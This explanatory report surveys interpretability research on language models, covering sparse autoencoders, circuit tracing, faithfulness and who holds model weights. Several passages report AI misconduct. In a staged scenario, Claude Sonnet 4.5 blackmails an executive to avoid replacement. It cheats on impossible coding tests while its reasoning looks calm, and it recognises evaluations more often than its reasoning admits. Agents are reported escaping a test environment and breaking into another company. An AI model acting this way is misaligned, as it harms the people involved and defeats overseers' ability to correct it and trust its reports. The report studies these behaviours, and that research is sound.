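# Whether interpretability research delivers verifiable explanations of deployed models' behaviour

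## What counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, and who can check it?

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Today it mainly studies large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in text and produce more text. Companies rely on these models to deal with customers and write software, and when a model gives a strange or harmful answer, they want to know why. The engineers who built it usually cannot tell them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how the models are made. Developers design a training process that produces the model's capabilities, but in almost all cases nobody understands the mechanisms that result.

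### From text to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the list standing for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Then a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the list and leave what was already there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a running sum:

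*activation after layer n = activation after layer n − 1 + attention output + MLP output*

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation, entry by entry, with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and adds up the products. It then turns the totals into probabilities, with higher totals giving higher probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next one.

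A person who has the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what each layer does, can follow every step of the model's computation exactly, repeat it, and change any number along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this person to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Even with this access, the person would not know why the model gave an answer, because the numbers have no labels. A language model does billions of multiplications and has no line of code like the one in older lending software that would decline applicants below a certain income.

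A network's individual units, its "neurons", often each respond to several unrelated things, so the obvious remedy of noting what each one responds to mostly fails. A network may also learn a method that nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a technique from signal analysis. Researchers worked out its method only after it had been trained.

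### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers therefore look for better units than the neuron. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a city or a tone of voice. A *circuit* is a set of connected model parts or features that together produce a particular behaviour. In an *intervention*, the researcher removes, replaces or adds something in the model's internal state and observes how the output changes.

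Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant on a language model. A customer writes that she is 71, lives on a pension of £14,000 a year and wants to borrow £20,000 for a new roof. The assistant replies that it cannot help with her application. At least three explanations are consistent with this reply.

- **Income.** A feature for "cannot afford the repayments" became active and drove the refusal.
- **Age.** The feature that mattered was "elderly person", and the size of the pension played no part.
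- **Advice.** The message resembled a request for personal financial advice, which the model's training had taught it to decline. A surgeon of 35 would have got the same reply.

The accounts all predict the sentence the customer saw, but each names a different circuit, and the bank's lawyers would care a great deal which account is right.

Rereading the reply won't show whether the customer's age caused the refusal. The bank could resend the message with the age changed to 35, which would help a little, but a 35-year-old pensioner is unusual, so the new message would differ in more than age. A more direct test is to keep the original message, suppress the "elderly person" feature, and see whether the model still refuses.

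Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a real case of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model (one that a company has released or is about to release). Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. Researchers found that features for Texas were active on the way to the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model worked out the answer through "Texas" and had not memorised it, but it is far from a full account. Anthropic concedes that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed may be an artefact of the tools.

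### Faithful and plausible explanations

The customer might ask the assistant why it turned her down, and it might write that her income is too low for a loan of this size. That answer would sound just as plausible if the real reason were her age.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader and *faithful* if it matches the computation the model performed. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

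A model's account of its own behaviour needs checking like any other explanation. In one harmless example, when a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found parallel paths, one estimating the sum roughly and another working out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

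Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, because raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A company that buys an explanation tool because it did well in user studies therefore can't assume that the tool's explanations are faithful.

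Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it will always fail to match the model on some input. It is more useful to measure how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter. They want an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs, because two procedures can reach the same outputs by different steps. By Anthropic's own description, its tracing work falls well short of that standard, though it may still be faithful enough to be useful in the Dallas example.

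An explanation can address a single decision, such as why the assistant turned down this customer, or a general pattern, such as whether it tends to turn down older customers. The two are easy to confuse. Sharkey and colleagues trace both interests through the history of the field. Researchers in an older line of work asked why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability, which studies internal mechanisms, grew out of asking how a model solves a general class of problems. Barez and colleagues find the same split within circuit research, where some studies follow the features behind the answer to a single query and others look for the parts that suffice to reproduce a capability across a whole dataset.

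Evidence about a single response doesn't necessarily hold for the model's general behaviour, or vice versa. If a trace of the roof-loan refusal showed that the age feature caused it, the bank would know that this can happen but not how often. A circuit that reproduces the assistant's average behaviour on ten thousand loan queries could still be the wrong explanation for the one query that leads to a complaint.

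### Three questions to ask of any explanation

What an explanation is worth to someone who depends on the model comes down to three questions.

1. Is the explanation true of the model's computation?
2. Does it hold for the model as deployed, on the inputs it meets in use?
3. Can anyone outside the developer check it?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the model's computation, and researchers test this mainly through interventions. An explanation that passes such tests can still fail in deployment. Anthropic's early traces each took a few hours of human effort, on prompts of only tens of words, while a bank's assistant has to process pages of standing instructions and any documents customers paste in. Barez and colleagues also point out that when a developer keeps updating a model after release, earlier test results apply to a previous version, and the mechanism behind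 a behaviour can change without any visible change in the behaviour.

Checking from outside is hard for a more mundane reason, which is that most outsiders do not have the weights.

### Who has the weights

*OPEN-1B* (2026) sorts current models into three tiers. Users can reach closed models, such as Claude Opus, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT Sol, only through an interface that the company controls. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. The developers of a few fully open models also publish the training process. To read or change a model's internal states, a researcher needs *weights access*, meaning possession of the learned numbers, which users of a closed model lack.

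In practice, a party's access to a model depends on its role. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical pattern after an incident. The developer has "white-box" access, which covers the weights and training data. A business that deploys someone else's model has "grey-box" access, which covers the logs, the standing instructions and the records of what the system did, but not the weights. An outside regulator starts with "black-box" access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Without the weights, the bank in the example can resend the customer's message in fifty variants but cannot suppress the age feature.

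Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask what researchers can legitimately conclude from closed models. For mechanistic claims their answer is nothing, since they know of no closed model whose provider gives out internal states. Even purely behavioural claims run into difficulties:

- Providers change models under the same name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March 2023 release and a June one, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% from one to the other.
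- The product is more than the model. The refusal might have come from a filter that the provider placed after the model, in which case all three accounts of it are wrong and no outsider could tell.
- Outsiders have limited control over how the software picks each token. Anthropic has since narrowed it further. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the "temperature" setting, which governs how random the choice is, from the October 2026 version of its interface.

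Open-weight models avoid most of this, and publicly funded services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States let researchers examine the internals of widely used ones for free. At Meta, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could study an open model and apply the lessons to a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, they gave eleven models from four families yes-or-no questions about a passage, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded how far each deletion moved the odds of the answer. They measured agreement between models by r², the share of the variation in one model's results that the other's account for. Between open and closed models, the median was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of the deletions, and models that agreed on the answer often differed in which sentences it depended on.

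The gap narrowed once the researchers controlled for which answer was correct, and it reversed on questions that both models got right, so some of the agreement on answers arises only because good models give right answers. Attention patterns, which show where a model draws information from, looked much alike across the open models, but they predicted almost nothing about how a closed model responded to the deletions (median r² below 0.01). The study had to exclude Claude and GPT-5 because their interfaces do not provide the probabilities it relied on.

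The remaining option is for developers to give outsiders access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) objects that access depends on developers' goodwill, and asks that external evaluators get the same access as internal ones, including to activations. Apollo tests models for deception, so it would benefit from this, but the objection is fair. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal states and reported that the model identified tests as tests more often than its written reasoning showed. An evaluator who sees only the written reasoning cannot check that finding.

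It is unclear how much access auditors need, despite calls for full access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which auditors with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the public interface did not. In the paper's own experiments on four open models, however, a small classifier trained to detect lies, an easier task than explaining them, needed only the hidden layer nearest the output, and access to more layers did not reliably help.

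Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

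Explanations are also harder to check because researchers have often examined an earlier version of a model than the one customers use. OpenAI supports independent evaluations on early checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is complete. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a method for turning activations into readable text and traced a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English queries in other languages, to its training data. Anthropic released the tools for several open models, so outsiders can try the method on those models but not on Claude.

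Even models that reach the public are eventually withdrawn. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet, the subject of a well-known 2024 study of features, in July 2025, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas experiment, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report for that model, has a long section on the model's internals and how they changed during training. Anthropic took the model out of service on its platforms on November 30, 2026. The company acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they are studying. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date.

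## What do the features found inside production models explain?

To test whether age caused the roof-loan refusal, the bank would need someone to find an "elderly person" feature among the thousands of numbers in an activation. Single neurons are the obvious place to look, but early results were discouraging. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata disputes the usual reading of such cases in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and recalls how hard to interpret the neurons in language models seemed in 2023. Anthropic's raters scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

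Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Their leading explanation has been the *superposition hypothesis*, which starts from the idea that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. If an activation has 1,000 numbers, at most 1,000 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be almost at right angles. A model could therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions, with some interference when overlapping features are active together. Such interference would be limited because most features are inactive most of the time. Each neuron would then take part in representing many features, so the inputs that activate it would seem unrelated.

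### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and nobody chooses the features in advance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, approximated each activation *x* in Claude 3 Sonnet as:

*x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

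Here *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is the direction that belongs to one feature, and each *f* is a number, never negative, for how active that feature is. The SAE computes an *f* by taking a weighted sum of the entries of *x*, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make this loss small on average:

*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)*

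The squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activation. The rest of the loss is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖d‖, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every *f* and stretching every *d* to match, without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two entries, and a dictionary has three features, each with a direction of length 1: "elderly person" at (1, 0), "loan application" at (0, 1) and "elderly loan applicant" at (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that *b* is zero and λ is 1. The customer's message produces the activation (3, 4), which can be written in several ways using these features.

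| Account of (3, 4) | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × "elderly person" + 4 × "loan application" | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 × "elderly loan applicant" | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4.5 × "elderly loan applicant" | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

Two of the accounts reproduce the activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. Reducing the strength from 5 to 4.5 lowers the loss further, which is why SAEs with this kind of penalty systematically underestimate how active features are. The SAE could detect the combined feature by computing 3 × the first entry + 4 × the second entry − 20. This gives 5 on the customer's message, but zero or less on (5, 0), an old person with no mention of a loan, and on (0, 5), a loan application with no sign of age.

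In the account with the lowest loss, the "elderly person" feature is zero on a message from a 71-year-old woman. The loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activation, so the feature combining age and the loan request would still give the lower loss even if the model later used the two separately.

### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers showed in 2023 that SAEs could find readable features in a one-layer model, but it was unclear whether the method would work on models in commercial use. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in production. They trained three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

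To label a feature, the researchers read the passages that activated it most strongly and looked for what they had in common. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then rated how well the label fit the text for about 1,000 activations of a feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The labels of four showcase features fit strong activations well and weak ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text.

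The team had picked the showcase features because they were easy to interpret. But when 100 random features were compared with 100 random neurons, the features were still rated more interpretable on average. These ratings only measure whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The team had more trouble measuring whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which the bank would need in order to catch every refusal in which age played a part.

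The steering demonstrations made the work famous. When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A feature for errors in computer code gives better evidence. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced the feature up, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. A feature for addition made the model treat a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as one that added them, and answer 3.

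The researchers had chosen these labels by looking at where the features were active, and the labels then predicted what would happen in texts where the features were inactive, which supports the labels. But five or ten times the maximum activation is far outside anything the team saw in ordinary text. Such an experiment shows what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from what the direction normally does.

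The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the data. The team estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that extracting the full set with their methods would take more computing power than training the model had. They also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into them because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

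### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

By 2026 Anthropic's researchers were measuring how internal states affected behaviour that would worry a safety team. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 without relying on an SAE for its main results. The researchers started from 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. Because they chose each label before computing its direction, they didn't have to guess what the direction stood for, though it could still pick up accidental properties of the stories. They reduced this risk by removing the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

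They also checked that the directions tracked meaning and not just vocabulary. In one test, they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion readings shifted as the dose became dangerous.

In one staged scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" direction, at 5% of the typical size of an activation, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Adding the "calm" direction also lowered the rate to 0%, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

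They ran a similar experiment on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted "desperate" at twice the earlier strength and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one transcript with added desperation, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and gave readers no reason to suspect desperation.

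"Desperation" is a better candidate than most for explaining the blackmail, because the blackmail rate rose and fell as the label would suggest. The drop to 0% is weaker evidence on its own than it seems, since adding "happy" and adding "sad" each lowered the rate too. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of it the model told the whole company about the affair instead of bargaining. A reader who knew only the labels would have predicted some of these effects and got others wrong.

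Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail experiments on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. It is therefore unclear whether the result also explains the released model's behaviour. The researchers take no position on whether the model feels anything.

### Which features will steer the model?

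A feature labelled "green" does not necessarily matter when a model says that grass is green. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of informal research notes, described two features that were both active on a question about the colour of grass. The features came from a method related to the SAE that covers several layers at once. They were most active on similar texts about green, and both directly raised the probability of words to do with green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

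The features had different effects because they fed different later features. The inert feature mainly fed features for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings that programmers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. So the feature did affect answers, but only for a kind of question that its label didn't indicate.

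The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the position of the right one from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last). Random ordering would give 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
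|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, plus the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus 4.7 was hardly better than chance at finding the feature that mattered in each of ten groups when given the evidence that researchers normally use to label features. The sample is small, and the team deliberately chose features that were hard to tell apart, but an auditor may well face the same difficulty. In Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic found several "desperation" features and tried them in a blackmail scenario, where the model normally recognises a test and refuses. Only one made the model blackmail. It fed into features about acting on desperation, whereas the others fed into features about discussing it.

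### What a dictionary misses and distorts

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% that no feature accounts for. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq extrapolated this from general trends. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that it seemed true but that converting the loss in performance to computing power is hard to do properly. Both were talking about the SAEs of 2024. Still, anyone who reads only the features will miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could include what they are looking for.

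Many entries in a large dictionary are also useless. Templeton and colleagues called a feature "dead" if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features working.

The live features depend on the size of the dictionary. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This *splitting* isn't necessarily an error, because a city can be one concept or eleven depending on the purpose, but what counts as "the feature for San Francisco" depends partly on the SAE.

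*Absorption* is more troublesome. In the toy dictionary above, the "elderly person" feature was at zero on the pensioner's message because the more specific "elderly loan applicant" feature represented the pensioner's age instead. If the bank monitored "elderly person" to see when age was a factor, it would get sensible readings on messages about birthdays and care homes, but zero on loan applications from old people.

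Barez and colleagues count absorption among the known failures of SAEs, together with duplicated features and instability between training runs. Training starts from random numbers, so two SAEs that learn from the same activations can end up with different dictionaries. An auditor who finds no feature for age in one dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model has none. There is also no known set of correct features that would show which dictionary is better. The training loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and researchers hope that this also produces readable features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs can also yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and steer concepts, according to the essay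 *Methodological disaster zone*.

### Too many features to read

Even a perfect dictionary would produce more features than a reader could easily examine. With 300 active features per token, a 500-token reply has 150,000 feature activations, many of which concern punctuation or word choice. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this number with a *turn-averaged SAE*, which averages the model's activations over a whole user or assistant message and rewrites that average as a sum of features. The reader gets one set of features per message instead of one per token.

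In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95. An ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what a reviewer would want to know.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the judge in a comparison of the two kinds of SAE. It correctly picked out a message from ten on the basis of its features 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific phrases. Asked which set described the message more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. Averaging seems to lose detail but capture the gist better, which may suit someone who has to review thousands of conversations. The judge's choices are evidence that a description is plausible,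 but they provide little evidence about whether those features influenced the reply. The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, rather than one of Anthropic's own models.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, who took part in the early work on image models and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes the field gave up on neurons too soon. The example that introduced superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata helped find it in 2019 but now argues that everyone misread it, because nothing later in the network uses that combination. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the image model studied then was interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that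 layer were interpretable.

The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. In Cammarata's view, many neurons that look polysemantic started with one job and extended it to related inputs. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and admits that the 90% depends on what counts as a single job.

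*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper published in November, reported the measurements. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, the "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

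Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs applies here too, since a small percentage rise in prediction error can mean a large loss of ability. More specific objections followed within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by a little-known group, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number kept, however, rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, which is too many for anyone to read even if each had a clear label.

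The group also found that Goodfire's count left out a "shared expert", a part of each layer that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

The choice of model may matter too. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, which send every token through the same MLP. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai traced much of this difference to the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert and so gives each neuron less variety to respond to, but has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, worries that neurons might look clean on everyday text but less so on gibberish, new patterns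 or attempts to trick the model, which are the cases for which people want interpretability in the first place.

Other groups have found support for the Goodfire view. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steering open models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained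 on labelled examples.

On this evidence, neurons in recent models are much more readable than the scores of 2023 suggested. This does not settle whether the idea of superposition is mistaken. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons. Goodfire also studied the neurons inside the MLPs, whereas the SAEs of 2024 decomposed the running sum that passes from layer to layer, which has no natural units to read. A model could have readable neurons and still hold features in superposition in that sum. Because Qwen's weights are public, an independent group could test Goodfire's numbers within three weeks, which no outsider could have done for Claude 3 Sonnet.

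### What a label explains

The label for a neuron or SAE feature usually comes from the texts that activate it, so it describes what the unit responds to, which can be quite different from the unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated label based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

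If the bank found an "elderly person" feature active on the refused message, it would learn only that the model had represented the customer's age, which she gave in the message. Only the suppression test could show that age caused the refusal, and the assistant might well still refuse without the feature, just as Anthropic's model still answered "green" without one of its green features.

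## Can the steps behind a single answer be traced?

Suppressing a feature can show that an answer depended on it, but not how the model got from the question to the feature or from the feature to the answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map those steps for one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

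The researchers train a more readable imitation of Claude, trace the steps in the imitation, and then check them in Claude itself. Most of the doubts about the results come from tracing the steps in an imitation rather than in Claude directly.

### Building a readable imitation

An SAE splits an activation into features, but it doesn't show how an MLP turns the features it receives into new ones. A *transcoder* is a network that learns to do the MLP's job in a more readable way. It takes what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out, with only a few features active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

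*strength of a feature = weighted sum of the entries of the activation at its layer, or zero if the sum is below a threshold*

*predicted MLP output at layer n = sum of (strength × direction for layer n) over all features in layers 1 to n*

Training reduces the squared error of these predictions, added up over all layers, plus a penalty for having many features active. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it is less likely than the SAE penalty in the pensioner example to make strong features look weak.

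The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. The researchers estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

The *replacement model* is the original model with the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and the attention steps unchanged. By itself, it is a mediocre imitation of the original. The team tested a replacement for a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original got right but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same top choice for the next token on 50% of these prompts.

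The researchers therefore repair the imitation separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output at every layer and position, and add that difference back as a fixed *error term*. They also copy the original's attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale activations, and hold both fixed. The repaired version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the two work the same way, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the transcoder had learned nothing.

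### From the imitation to a graph

With attention held fixed, the influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

*contribution of feature A to feature B = strength of A × weight from A to B*

The weight covers every route from A to B that doesn't pass through another feature. The contributions to B from features, error terms and prompt tokens add up exactly to B's total input.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has a total input of 10. A "Texas" feature contributes 6 (its strength of 4 times a weight of 1.5), a "say a capital" feature contributes 3, and another feature subtracts 1. Error terms contribute the remaining 2. A researcher could account for 8 of the 10 in words. The other 2 come from computation that the transcoder failed to capture.

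An *attribution graph* is a diagram of all these contributions that lead to one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions, so the researchers prune the graph. They score each feature by the combined strength of all its paths to the output and keep the features responsible for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves one feature in ten and about one connection in 500, but hundreds of features often remain.

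People then read the remaining features, label them, and group those that do the same job on this prompt. In a graph for completing an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered for the acronym was that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. Grouping remains a matter of judgement, although Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring any interventions, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results.

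So far, the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The Dallas question from the start of the report is the standard example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The simplified graph has four main connections:

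- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of "Austin".
- "Dallas" features also raise the probability of "Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but barely affected the "Texas" ones. Without the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital.

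To make the swap, the researchers first ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

This is strong evidence that Haiku's answer depended on first identifying the state, because the prediction was so specific. Many kinds of damage could have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but few would have made it say "Sacramento".

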